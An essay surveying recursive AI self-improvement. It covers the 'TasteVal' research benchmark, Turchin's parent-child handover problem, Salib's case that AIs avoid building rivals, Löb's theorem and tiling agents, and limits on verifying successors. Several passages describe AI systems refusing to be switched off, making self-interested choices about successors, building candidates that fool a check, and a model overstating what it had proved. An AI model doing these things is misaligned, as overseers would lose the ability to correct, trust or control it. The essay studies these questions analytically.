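A network can help build a better network without doing either. It can change the training program or data, train several versions, and keep the best. So a designer needs to understand the training procedure but not the network it produces, and Loosemore and Goertzel's condition is too strict if it requires the AI to understand its weights. Designers who work by trial and error still can't plan far ahead, though, because nobody knows what a change will do until they try it. Making an AI comprehensible would help planning more than making it faster, since its designer might be able to calculate in advance what a change would do, as Fermi did for his reactor.

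### Smarter designers have smarter successors

Even a machine that understood itself perfectly would face a version of its makers' problem. If a machine, M1, builds a better designer, M2, then M1 can't foresee M2's choices in full detail, just as people couldn't foresee M1's. Vingean uncertainty returns at every level. M1 can design machines that people couldn't, but it may still be unable to plan more than one successor ahead.

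This is a good argument about complete designs, but the planning horizon could still grow in other respects. First, a designer that can't foresee everything may still foresee nearly everything. Suppose a design depends on 20 independent decisions. A designer that predicts each of its successor's decisions with 99% accuracy will get all 20 right 82% of the time. With 90% accuracy, that falls to 12%. Accuracy is likely to be higher when the successor is only slightly smarter, so a designer should be able to foresee more successors when the steps are small, though not necessarily a larger total gain in intelligence.

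Partial foresight could also improve along the chain if understanding grew faster than the machines' complexity, but there is no general reason to expect that. A smarter designer has better theories, but it needs them to predict a more complicated successor, so the added complexity could cancel out the better theories. Foresight has the best prospects near a ceiling on intelligence, if there is one. Few discoveries would be left to make there, so the last machines in the chain might be able to plan all the way to the end.

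A further problem is why a designer's predictions should improve at all. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, uses a model of a Bayesian reasoner, one that starts with some beliefs and revises them according to the evidence. It concludes that there are important limits to how far an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. This makes sense, since an agent doesn't get new evidence about the world by rewriting its own code. The limit may be fairly loose for a machine that designs AI, because it can get much of the evidence it needs by training other AI systems and seeing how they perform, though these experiments take time and chips.

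### How well AI systems judge experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether AI systems are good at choosing such experiments. Their test, *TasteVal*, consists of eight AI research problems, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them. A problem they decided not to use illustrates the format: out of about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages, choose the 500 million that will best train a small language model.

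The AI being tested acts as a Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A separate AI, the same one every time, writes and runs the code, so the Researcher's programming ability doesn't affect the score. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models six attempts at each problem. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

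Their main measure is how efficiently a Researcher uses computing time. If the expert takes 20 hours to reach a certain score and the model takes 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a given result, which would make a step take less time without necessarily making it larger.

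In a part of the study that bears more directly on foresight, Jaffe and Sherburn asked various models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each experiment and the record of earlier ones in the same attempt. On their scale of average error, guessing that the score will be the same as last time gives 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because scores vary randomly between runs. Models have now closed about half of that gap, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030. Foresight does seem to grow with ability, but slowly, and each of these predictions covers only a single experiment.

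Extra thinking might also be able to replace some experiments. When the researchers made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment early. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

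If M2 depends on new ideas, it matters whether AI systems can have them. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, and a search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found none either. But the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so the result may have more to do with the limit of 40 hours of computing than with the models' abilities.

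*TasteVal* measures judgement about experiments, not the ability to plan over several generations of AI. The Researcher never designs its own successor, and it sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next. It also has a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Someone planning three successors ahead would have no quick results to learn from and might have no agreed score.

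### Testing a successor and handing over to it

The lack of a clear score is part of what Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, calls the testing problem. Turchin considers testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement. To illustrate how many games it takes to confirm a 1% improvement, Turchin uses the example of a new version of a chess program that wins 5,050 of 10,000 games against the old version. But 10,000 games are too few. If there are no draws, a program that is no better than its opponent will win at least this share of the games about one time in six. Reducing that chance to about one in forty would take some 40,000 games.

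The rules of chess decide who won, but a machine that has passed the human level will be working on unsolved problems, so it may be unable to measure how hard they are or how well it is doing. It also has to look for rare faults. To be 95% sure that a fault occurs less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without seeing it. The number of states a machine can be in grows exponentially with its complexity, and Turchin expects the amount of testing to grow with it. Testing is even harder to avoid with neural networks, because a designer who can't find a fault by reading the weights has to rely on tests.

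Testing could undo much of the advantage of speed. Take the machine that completes a step every week, and suppose each successor takes twice as long to test as the one before, so that the steps last one week, two weeks, four weeks and so on. The machine would complete five steps in the first year instead of 52, and the first ten would take nearly twenty years. It could save time by testing only every third successor, say, but then it would have to rely on its predictions about the two in between.

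Turchin's parent-child problem arises when an AI improves itself by editing a copy, which is safer than editing itself while running because that may cause a crash. The original is the parent and the copy is the child. Once the child is ready, the parent has to check that it is more capable, free of serious bugs and still committed to the parent's goals, and be able to switch it off if it fails. If the child passes, the parent has to let itself be switched off instead. Either AI might refuse to be switched off.

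A smaller step in capability from parent to child makes the child easier to control, but harder to tell apart from its parent. A handful of tests can show that a much more capable child is better, while a slightly more capable one takes a huge number. Turchin expects an AI to prefer gradual changes. Whatever the step size, once a parent has handed over control it can no longer correct anything, so any plan it had for later generations depends on the child.

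### Whether a machine would want a successor

Most writers on the subject assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets out the usual reasons. Whatever an AI's goals are, it can achieve them better if it is more capable, and it has a reason to keep those goals as it improves. A person might like a higher IQ, but would refuse a brain implant that provided one if it also made them want to kill their loved ones.

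Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that these two incentives conflict. An AI that doesn't know how to pass on its goals would be creating a more capable rival, so it has the same reason as people to avoid building a smarter AI. (When Salib writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.) Such an AI doesn't need to foresee its successor's design, but it needs to settle the successor's goals.

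Salib explains why the AI could fail if it tried to give its successor the same goal. Suppose engineers train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, and it makes them by bending metal. It may come to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the standard of the original reward, but a disaster by the first AI's standard, because it will use up all the metal on casting.

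Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment, they trained an AI to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were always scarce, then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. To pass on a goal like this, an AI would have to find it among billions of weights, so it would again face the problem of understanding its own design.

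Salib thinks that what happens next depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with their own goals. An AI that learned to align successors first could improve itself without a pause. Salib thinks this is unlikely. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment, so AIs will probably acquire the abilities in that order too. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

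One reply is that some improvements, such as running on faster chips or making exact copies of itself, don't put an AI's goals at risk. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe, but notes that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that a very large increase in speed might change its priorities. Copies would compete with an AI whose goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends. These answers are weaker than the main argument. An AI could rent chips instead of making them, and copies would help an AI whose goal was to have as much metal bent as possible, no matter who bent it.

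Another suggestion is that an AI could change itself a little at a time and undo any change that altered its goals. Salib replied to readers on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to change them back. This is right if the altered AI is in charge of undoing the change, but not if the original AI keeps the altered version under control until the tests are finished. The original would still need a test that reveals the altered version's goals.

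*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds to the related claim that an AI won't improve itself unless somebody gives it the desire to. It argues that the benefits are so great that even a machine programmed with a "revulsion" to self-improvement would look for a way to get them without triggering the revulsion. This only partly answers Salib's argument. His AI objects to creating a rival, so a workaround would have to avoid creating one, for instance by building narrow tools with no goals of their own.

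A bigger difficulty is that an AI could recognise the danger and take the risk anyway. Suppose it has a 10% chance of achieving its goal as it is, a 90% chance if it improves itself and keeps the goal, and no chance if the goal changes. Improving itself then raises its overall chance of success as long as it is more than about 11% likely to keep the goal. An AI that expected people to replace it soon would lose even less by taking the risk.

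An AI's preferences matter only if it can act on them. Salib acknowledges that people might push AI past the human level themselves, and says his argument doesn't cover tools that improve AI without any idea of their own goals. Companies now decide which systems to train, and AI is already speeding up some of that work. The models in *TasteVal* did research on improving AI when asked to, though two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight problems. On the skill that *TasteVal* measures, the best model has already passed the human experts, with no sign of a plateau. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which was about what AIs would do if they could choose.

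## What a designer can prove about its successors

Salib's cautious AI would have much less reason to avoid self-improvement if it could be certain that its successor would serve the same goals. Tests can't provide that certainty over a long chain of successors. If a machine were going to change itself a billion times, its makers would need some 300 billion faultless test runs of each change to be 99% sure that none would go wrong. A mathematical proof that each change is safe could replace those tests.

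In general, a machine that relied on proof couldn't prove the safety of a successor that reasons the same way it does. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system (a fixed list of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them) that includes ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so T can prove things about its own proofs as well as about numbers. Logicians write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T", where φ can be any statement.

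Anyone who relies on T presumably believes that if T proves a statement, the statement is true. In symbols, this is □φ → φ. One might expect T to prove this too, for every φ. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only when it already proves φ itself:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Suppose φ is the statement that 0 = 1. If T proved "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, and would be useless. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved at the time. If T proved the seemingly safe claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, T would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it was true.

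The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then φ."

1. L is equivalent to □L → φ, and T proves that they are equivalent.
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → φ. It also proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe. Putting the two together, T proves φ.
3. The reasoning in step 2 is simple enough to carry out inside T. So T proves □L → □φ.
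4. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 3, this means that T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By step 2, T proves φ.

So, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself only about questions that it has already settled.

### Why a machine can't approve its equal

Suppose a machine, M1, controls the floodgates of a dam. It acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it won't flood the town below. M1 is considering handing the dam over to M2, a faster machine that follows the same rule with the same T. The handover is also an action, so M1 must first prove in T that it is safe.

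M1 can read M2's program. It can therefore prove that whenever M2 takes an action *a*, there is a proof in T that *a* is safe:

M2 does *a* → □Safe(*a*)

But M1 needs to prove something slightly different:

M2 does *a* → Safe(*a*)

The missing step is □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that it can prove safe. M1 could find those proofs itself, one for each action M2 might take, but then it would have to do all of M2's reasoning in advance. A single proof of the implication for every action would be worse, because T would have to prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates at once.

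If T never proves anything false, M2 is exactly as safe as M1. An engineer who trusts T can see this immediately, but only by relying on a belief about T that T can't prove. M1 can't even rely on its own notes. If they record that it proved an action safe yesterday but the proof is lost, M1 has to prove the action safe again before acting.

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning under Vingean uncertainty, as Deep Blue's programmers did, especially about a system much like yourself. The designer M1 may use general statements about its successor M2, such as "every action M2 takes is safe", but it can't check M2's actions one by one. A property "tiles" if each agent in a chain can approve a successor with the same property, so that it repeats like a tile across a floor. The Löbian obstacle is that the property of acting only on proofs in the theory T doesn't tile, at least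 in this simple form.

Few people expect AI systems to work like M1. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they had no better mathematical model of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor. The standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the option with the highest expected value, does not account for the fact that a designer can't predict such a successor in detail.

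### A countdown of trust

M1 can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker proof system. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that T0 is sound, meaning that everything T0 proves is true. T2 adds the assumption that T1 is sound, and T3 does the same for T2.

A machine that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, because T3 supplies the missing step by assuming that any action T2 proves safe is safe. The T2 machine can approve a T1 machine in the same way, and the T1 machine can approve a T0 machine. The chain ends there, after three handovers, because the T0 machine can't approve another T0 machine. It could approve a successor that used only part of arithmetic, but repeating that would also weaken each successor until the chain ended. A T3 machine can't approve a T4 machine either. T4 includes everything in T3, so if T3 could prove T4 sound, it could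 prove itself sound.

The first machine uses T3, which includes all the weaker systems, so it can prove in advance that all three successors will be safe without knowing their designs or what they will do. For this one property, its planning horizon is three steps. The successors can also be more capable than their makers despite having weaker logic. A T2 machine with chips a thousand times faster would find most useful proofs long before the T3 machine did, and engineering is unlikely to depend much on the one assumption the T2 machine lacks.

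Starting with a higher number gives a longer countdown. A machine that started with T1,000,000 could have a million handovers, which would take about 19,000 years at one a week but only 17 minutes at a thousand a second. Since the designer can choose any starting number, the countdown needn't run out in practice. The arrangement is still odd, because every improvement to the machine also weakens its mathematics, and no machine in the chain can approve a successor with a standard of proof as strong as its own.

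Even starting at infinity doesn't help. Ordinals extend the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, ... beyond the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. There is always a larger ordinal, but every descent ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

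The same thing happens with proof systems. Let T-omega combine T0, T1, T2 and all the others. A designer using T-omega can approve a successor that uses any one of them, but it has to choose one, and the system's number then falls with each generation, reaching zero after finitely many steps.

### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to keep deductive power from running out as each agent builds the next. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes both as allowing an infinite sequence of agents in which each can use a proof to justify activating the next, and deductive power never falls below a level fixed at the start.

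The first is an endless sequence of systems in which each assumes that the next is sound. Without further restrictions this fails, because the first system can show that its own proofs also work in the second. It can therefore prove itself sound, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore made the assumption conditional. System *n* assumes that the next is sound only if *n* doesn't encode a proof that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contradicts itself. A machine can check this condition for any particular *n*, but arithmetic can't prove that it holds for every *n*, so the first system can no longer use the same argument to prove itself sound.

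The drawback is that the first system proves that set theory contradicts itself, which almost no mathematician believes. It also seems unwise to begin a chain of ever more powerful machines with one that proves something false.

The second method introduces a number *k*, about which the machines have no information except what follows if it is positive. When a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its maker may conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps, provided that *k* is greater than zero. From outside the system, *k* can be arbitrarily large, so the method works for chains of any length. It is hard to say what *k* represents, or what it would mean for a machine to believe anything about it.

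Weaver suggests letting the new agent think but not act. M2 could search for proofs and pass them to M1, which would check each one and move the gates itself. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so M1 would gain a good deal from M2's intelligence. But M2 would then be an assistant to M1, and it couldn't build M3 because it couldn't act.

A similar idea is to let the machine rewrite only some of its own code. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, an AI Alignment Forum post about this research, preferred to assume that the learning algorithm stays fixed, as AlphaZero's did, while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. This would be a smaller restriction than Weaver's, but it rules out the strong self-improvement a seed AI is supposed to achieve.

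A designer can also change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on three properties of provability. First, if T proves a statement, T can prove that it does so. Second, T can prove that a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A together give a proof of B. Third, T can prove that it has the first property. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have matching properties and become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to weaken one of the three properties or give up some self-trust. For example, an agent might know something without knowing that it knows it.

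Limiting the length of proofs is less promising. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, so a length limit does not remove the obstacle in general. The theorem can therefore still apply to real machines, even though they can't search through infinitely many proofs.

### Trust without certainty

The obstacle arises because M1 demands certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. That removed the obstacle, but it didn't show that any particular kind of agent would approve successors like itself. Demski and his co-authors set out to prove this for specific kinds of agent.

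One agent trusts another, in the sense used here, if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two agents may be a machine and its successor, or the same machine at different times. A set of properties tiles if the earlier agent trusts the later one to keep them.

Whether an agent tiles depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses you $10. An AI that reconsidered its options after each new fact would refuse to pay. Before the toss, it would therefore have a reason to turn itself into an AI that pays, so its way of making decisions does not tile. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision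 theory, an agent does whatever it would have committed to in advance, so it pays and has nothing to gain here by rewriting itself.

An updateless agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. The simplest theorem in *Understanding Trust* is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues admit that this result is not very informative, because the agent makes all its decisions at once and so has no later decision-maker to trust.

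A more realistic theorem applies to an agent that makes each decision as it comes. The agent knows that it will use the same rule tomorrow, but not what the rule will tell it to do. It still doesn't prefer to modify itself, but the proof needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification can change only one response to one situation, which is far less than designing a new mind. The agent must also know or overestimate how valuable its future choice will be before it knows what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have thought of the move. They acknowledge that this assumption nearly breaks the rule that a designer can't foresee what a smarter successor will work out.

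Dropping that assumption requires a theory of agents that haven't yet thought everything through. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one, because it describes an ideal reasoner that already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would never give a 10% probability to the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7, though this is a sensible estimate for anyone who hasn't calculated the digit. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise offer you a set of bets that you would accept and were certain to lose. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires roughly that no bookmaker with limited computing power can keep taking your money for ever. An agent that meets this weaker standard can reason about its own beliefs without running into Löb's theorem.

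Logical induction's main weakness is that its guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it hasn't had time to think. This is particularly awkward for updateless decision theory, in which the agent is supposed to act on the commitments it would have made at the beginning.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* continues this work by replacing the knowledge the agent was assumed to have with learning. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by a small amount, its preference for modifying itself can grow by at most that amount. As the agent learns, the average error shrinks to zero. The proof requires either further assumptions about how the agent's decisions affect each other or a commitment to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. The agent can try out a modification by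 acting once as the modified version would, so it can learn without changing itself irreversibly.

An average that shrinks to zero still allows infinitely many serious errors, as long as they become rare. An agent could meet this condition while making terrible decisions on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one of those could be the decision to hand over the dam. The proof also assumes that the modified agent keeps the same system of beliefs. A successor with a separate system, which M2 might well have, would need a new proof.

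Demski has since moved on to a model closer to how people develop AI. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, a second represents AI progress, and the question is when the first should trust the second. In *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post, Demski describes two months of work on this with Anson Berns, during which Anthropic's Claude produced much of the mathematics and checked it with the proof checker Lean. Demski and Berns found large gaps several times between what Claude said it had proved and what Lean had checked. Demski adds that the model ignores self-fulfilling predictions, and that even a correct proof can't show whether a model resembles reality.

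### Alexander's theorem

An argument against intelligence explosions also relies on the fact that every countdown from an ordinal must end. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander imagines an agent that is shut in an empty room and spends eternity listing the mathematical facts it knows. He ranks such agents by the ordinals they can recognise.

An agent needs a finite description of an ordinal to recognise it, and Alexander uses computer programs as descriptions. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. In general, if everything a program prints stands for an ordinal, the program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. So a program that endlessly prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω.

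An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose codes it knows to be codes for ordinals. For example, an agent that knows this only of codes for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has rank 5. Rank serves as a measure of intelligence because getting from the finite numbers to ω requires noticing a pattern and finding a way to go beyond it. Alexander conjectures that each further step of this kind takes more intelligence than the one before.

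Suppose agent A knows agent B's code and knows that everything B knows is true. Alexander then says that A "totally endorses" B, and proves that A must have a higher rank than B. A can use B's code to write a program that prints every code that B recognises. Because A knows that B is truthful, it knows that all of these are codes for ordinals, and so that the program is itself a code for an ordinal. That ordinal is the smallest one above all those that B recognises, which is B's rank. Since A recognises a code for B's rank, A's own rank must be higher.

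For example, if B has rank 5, A's program prints codes for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the program stands for 5. A's rank is therefore at least 6.

So there can't be an endless chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their ranks would decrease forever, and ordinals can't do that. This conclusion is not about ranks, so it holds even if they are a poor measure of intelligence. An agent also can't totally endorse itself, as William Reinhardt had already shown in 1985, because its rank would have to be higher than itself.

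Alexander applies the theorem to machines that design other machines. The designer presumably knows its successor's code and, if it wants the successor to be intelligent, will presumably design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. The designer then totally endorses its successor, so the successor is less intelligent than the designer, and an intelligence explosion can't begin. Alexander presents this as a reason for scepticism about intelligence explosions, not as a proof that they are impossible.

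The weak point is the assumption about truthfulness, because a designer can try to make a successor truthful without knowing whether it has succeeded. The proof systems in the countdown provide a counterexample. A machine that uses T0 can write the program for a machine that uses T1, since it only has to add the assumption that T0 is sound. The T1 machine knows the T0 machine's code and assumes that the T0 machine is truthful, so by Alexander's theorem the T1 machine has the higher rank. The T0 machine knows the code of this higher-ranked successor but can't prove that the successor is truthful.

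Designers of today's AI systems are even further from total endorsement. They can copy a trained network's weights, so in a sense they know its code, but they also know that such networks sometimes output false statements. Alexander's theorem does not rule out the next network being more intelligent than its designers.

The ranking also leaves out most of what matters for designing AI. It assumes an agent with unlimited time in an empty room, so it doesn't measure speed or the ability to run experiments. A successor could be far better than its maker at designing chips and training networks, yet recognise fewer ordinals. Alexander replies to such complaints that IQ tests are also imperfect measures of intelligence. That defends the ranking as a rough guide, but the argument works only if the ranking tracks design ability in the cases where one machine builds another.

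A real machine also keeps learning after its maker has finished building it. Alexander suggests that one could tell the maker exactly what the successor had observed up to any given moment. The maker would then fully know the successor again, but only after the successor had made those observations, and it would still have to know that the successor had drawn no false conclusions from them.

Even when each designer totally endorses the next, the theorem excludes only endless chains. Chalmers's argument for an explosion needs perhaps a hundred steps, and a descending sequence of ordinals can have any finite length. A single designer could also produce better and better machines forever, like the master agent Alexander describes, whose sub-agents are all less intelligent than itself. If the master had rank ω, its sub-agents could have ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on.

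Alexander points out another exception. Two machines could design a third together, each writing part of its code and keeping that part secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem wouldn't apply, and the third machine could outrank both. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin law, an old principle in biology that no line of organisms can reproduce forever without sex. But the secrecy doesn't contribute anything to the design, and a lone designer that didn't check whether its successor was truthful would escape the theorem too.

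### Building a successor without certifying it

A designer that doesn't insist on proof could use an automatic check to decide whether to accept each proposed successor. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such check can be perfect. In their model, no program that always finishes with an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

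For any check that accepts or rejects candidate successors, one can build a candidate that contains a copy of the check and runs it on itself. The candidate behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Letting the check make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Nor can any program search a list of proposals and always find a real improvement when the list contains one.

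A machine can still improve. A check that rejects everything never accepts a bad successor, and one that accepts only successors with a simple proof of improvement will miss some good ones but may still approve many. The theorem is about a check that must handle every possible program, while a designer can choose to build something that is easy to check. However, an AI that understands how its developers test it could produce something like a candidate that behaves differently depending on the verdict.

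Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the check runs each candidate for a limited time and there are only finitely many candidates. But the check can then guarantee only a better score on the limited test, and they construct a chain of successors in which this score rises at every step while the true quality falls. For example, if a test runs each new version for an hour, every version might finish more tasks in that hour than the last but also have a new fault that appears on the second day.

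Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem either. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower in which one system checks the AI, another checks the first checker, and so on. No general method can decide whether a checker that modifies itself will still give the right verdicts afterwards, so each added checker has the same problem as the system it checks.

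How much this matters depends on how errors add up. If every step carries a one in a thousand risk of an accident, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 37%, and the chance of getting through 5,000 is under 1%. If the risk starts at one in a thousand and halves each time, the total risk never reaches 0.2%, however long the chain. But *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) points out that the check must also keep accepting improvements. If the chance of accepting one starts at 50% and also halves each time, the machine will make only one improvement on average, however long it runs. A check based on valid proofs never accepts an unsafe successor, so the risk doesn't build up, but the chain will still stop if the machine runs out of improvements that it can prove safe.

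The logical results therefore don't stop a designer from building a successor that it can't certify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the Löbian obstacle as a bar to fully certifying a successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. An intelligence explosion requires each machine to build a better one, but not to prove anything about it. The obstacle would slow an explosion only if the designers refused to build what they couldn't certify.

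AI companies today don't prove their models safe before using them to help develop the next ones. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the formal results on preserving goals apply to idealised agents under particular conditions. Researchers don't yet know how well systems based on language models would preserve their goals over a long series of updates.

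## Whether small steps are enough for an explosion

A chain of machines that nobody has certified could still produce an intelligence explosion if the improvements from one machine to the next add up to a large enough gain. If the improvements shrink quickly, the chain could continue forever with very little total gain. Small steps may be enough, depending on how the gains change along the chain and how long each generation takes.

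### Von Neumann's threshold

The chain requires machines that can build something more complicated than themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann noticed that two opposite views of this can each seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as assembly rules, which suggests that complexity falls with every generation. Yet living things descend from far simpler ones, which suggests that complexity can rise. By complexity, or "complication", von Neumann meant how difficult and involved an object's tasks can be, not how intricate the object is.

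In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of spare parts of about a dozen kinds. It has three components. A builder assembles whatever its instructions describe, a copier duplicates the instructions, and a controller puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe a builder, a copier and a controller, the machine reproduces itself. Because the copier duplicates the instructions, they don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would lead to an infinite regress.

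The builder can make machines more complicated than itself because the extra complexity comes from the instructions. The instructions can also describe an additional device, and the machine can still reproduce after a random change to that part of the instructions. Its descendants can therefore change a little at a time.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), published after his death, he guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) gave a formal proof that such a threshold exists, and that in most cases descendants have less capacity to reproduce than their parents.

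This removes an objection in principle to the chain, and it sets no minimum step size, since a machine above the threshold can build one that is only slightly more complex. But von Neumann's builder doesn't invent anything, so better instructions have to be supplied by somebody or arise by chance.

There may be a similar threshold for design. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that an AI cannot usefully improve AI until it is competent at computer science, much as mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice. He also suggests the threshold could be lower, since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight by trying an enormous number of organisms. An AI might be worse at research than a human but try far more ideas. It could also use each improvement to search for the next, whereas natural selection did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose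 later mutations.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three premises, each of which assumes that nothing such as a disaster or a deliberate ban intervenes:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

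Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that if evolution could produce human intelligence without planning, engineers should be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on an extendible method, Chalmers's term for a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thinks that even if the first human-level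 AI were a simulated brain, it would help people find an extendible method.

An extendible method provides at least one step up, but the third premise requires the steps to continue. For this, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, since a 10% improvement might lead to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on.

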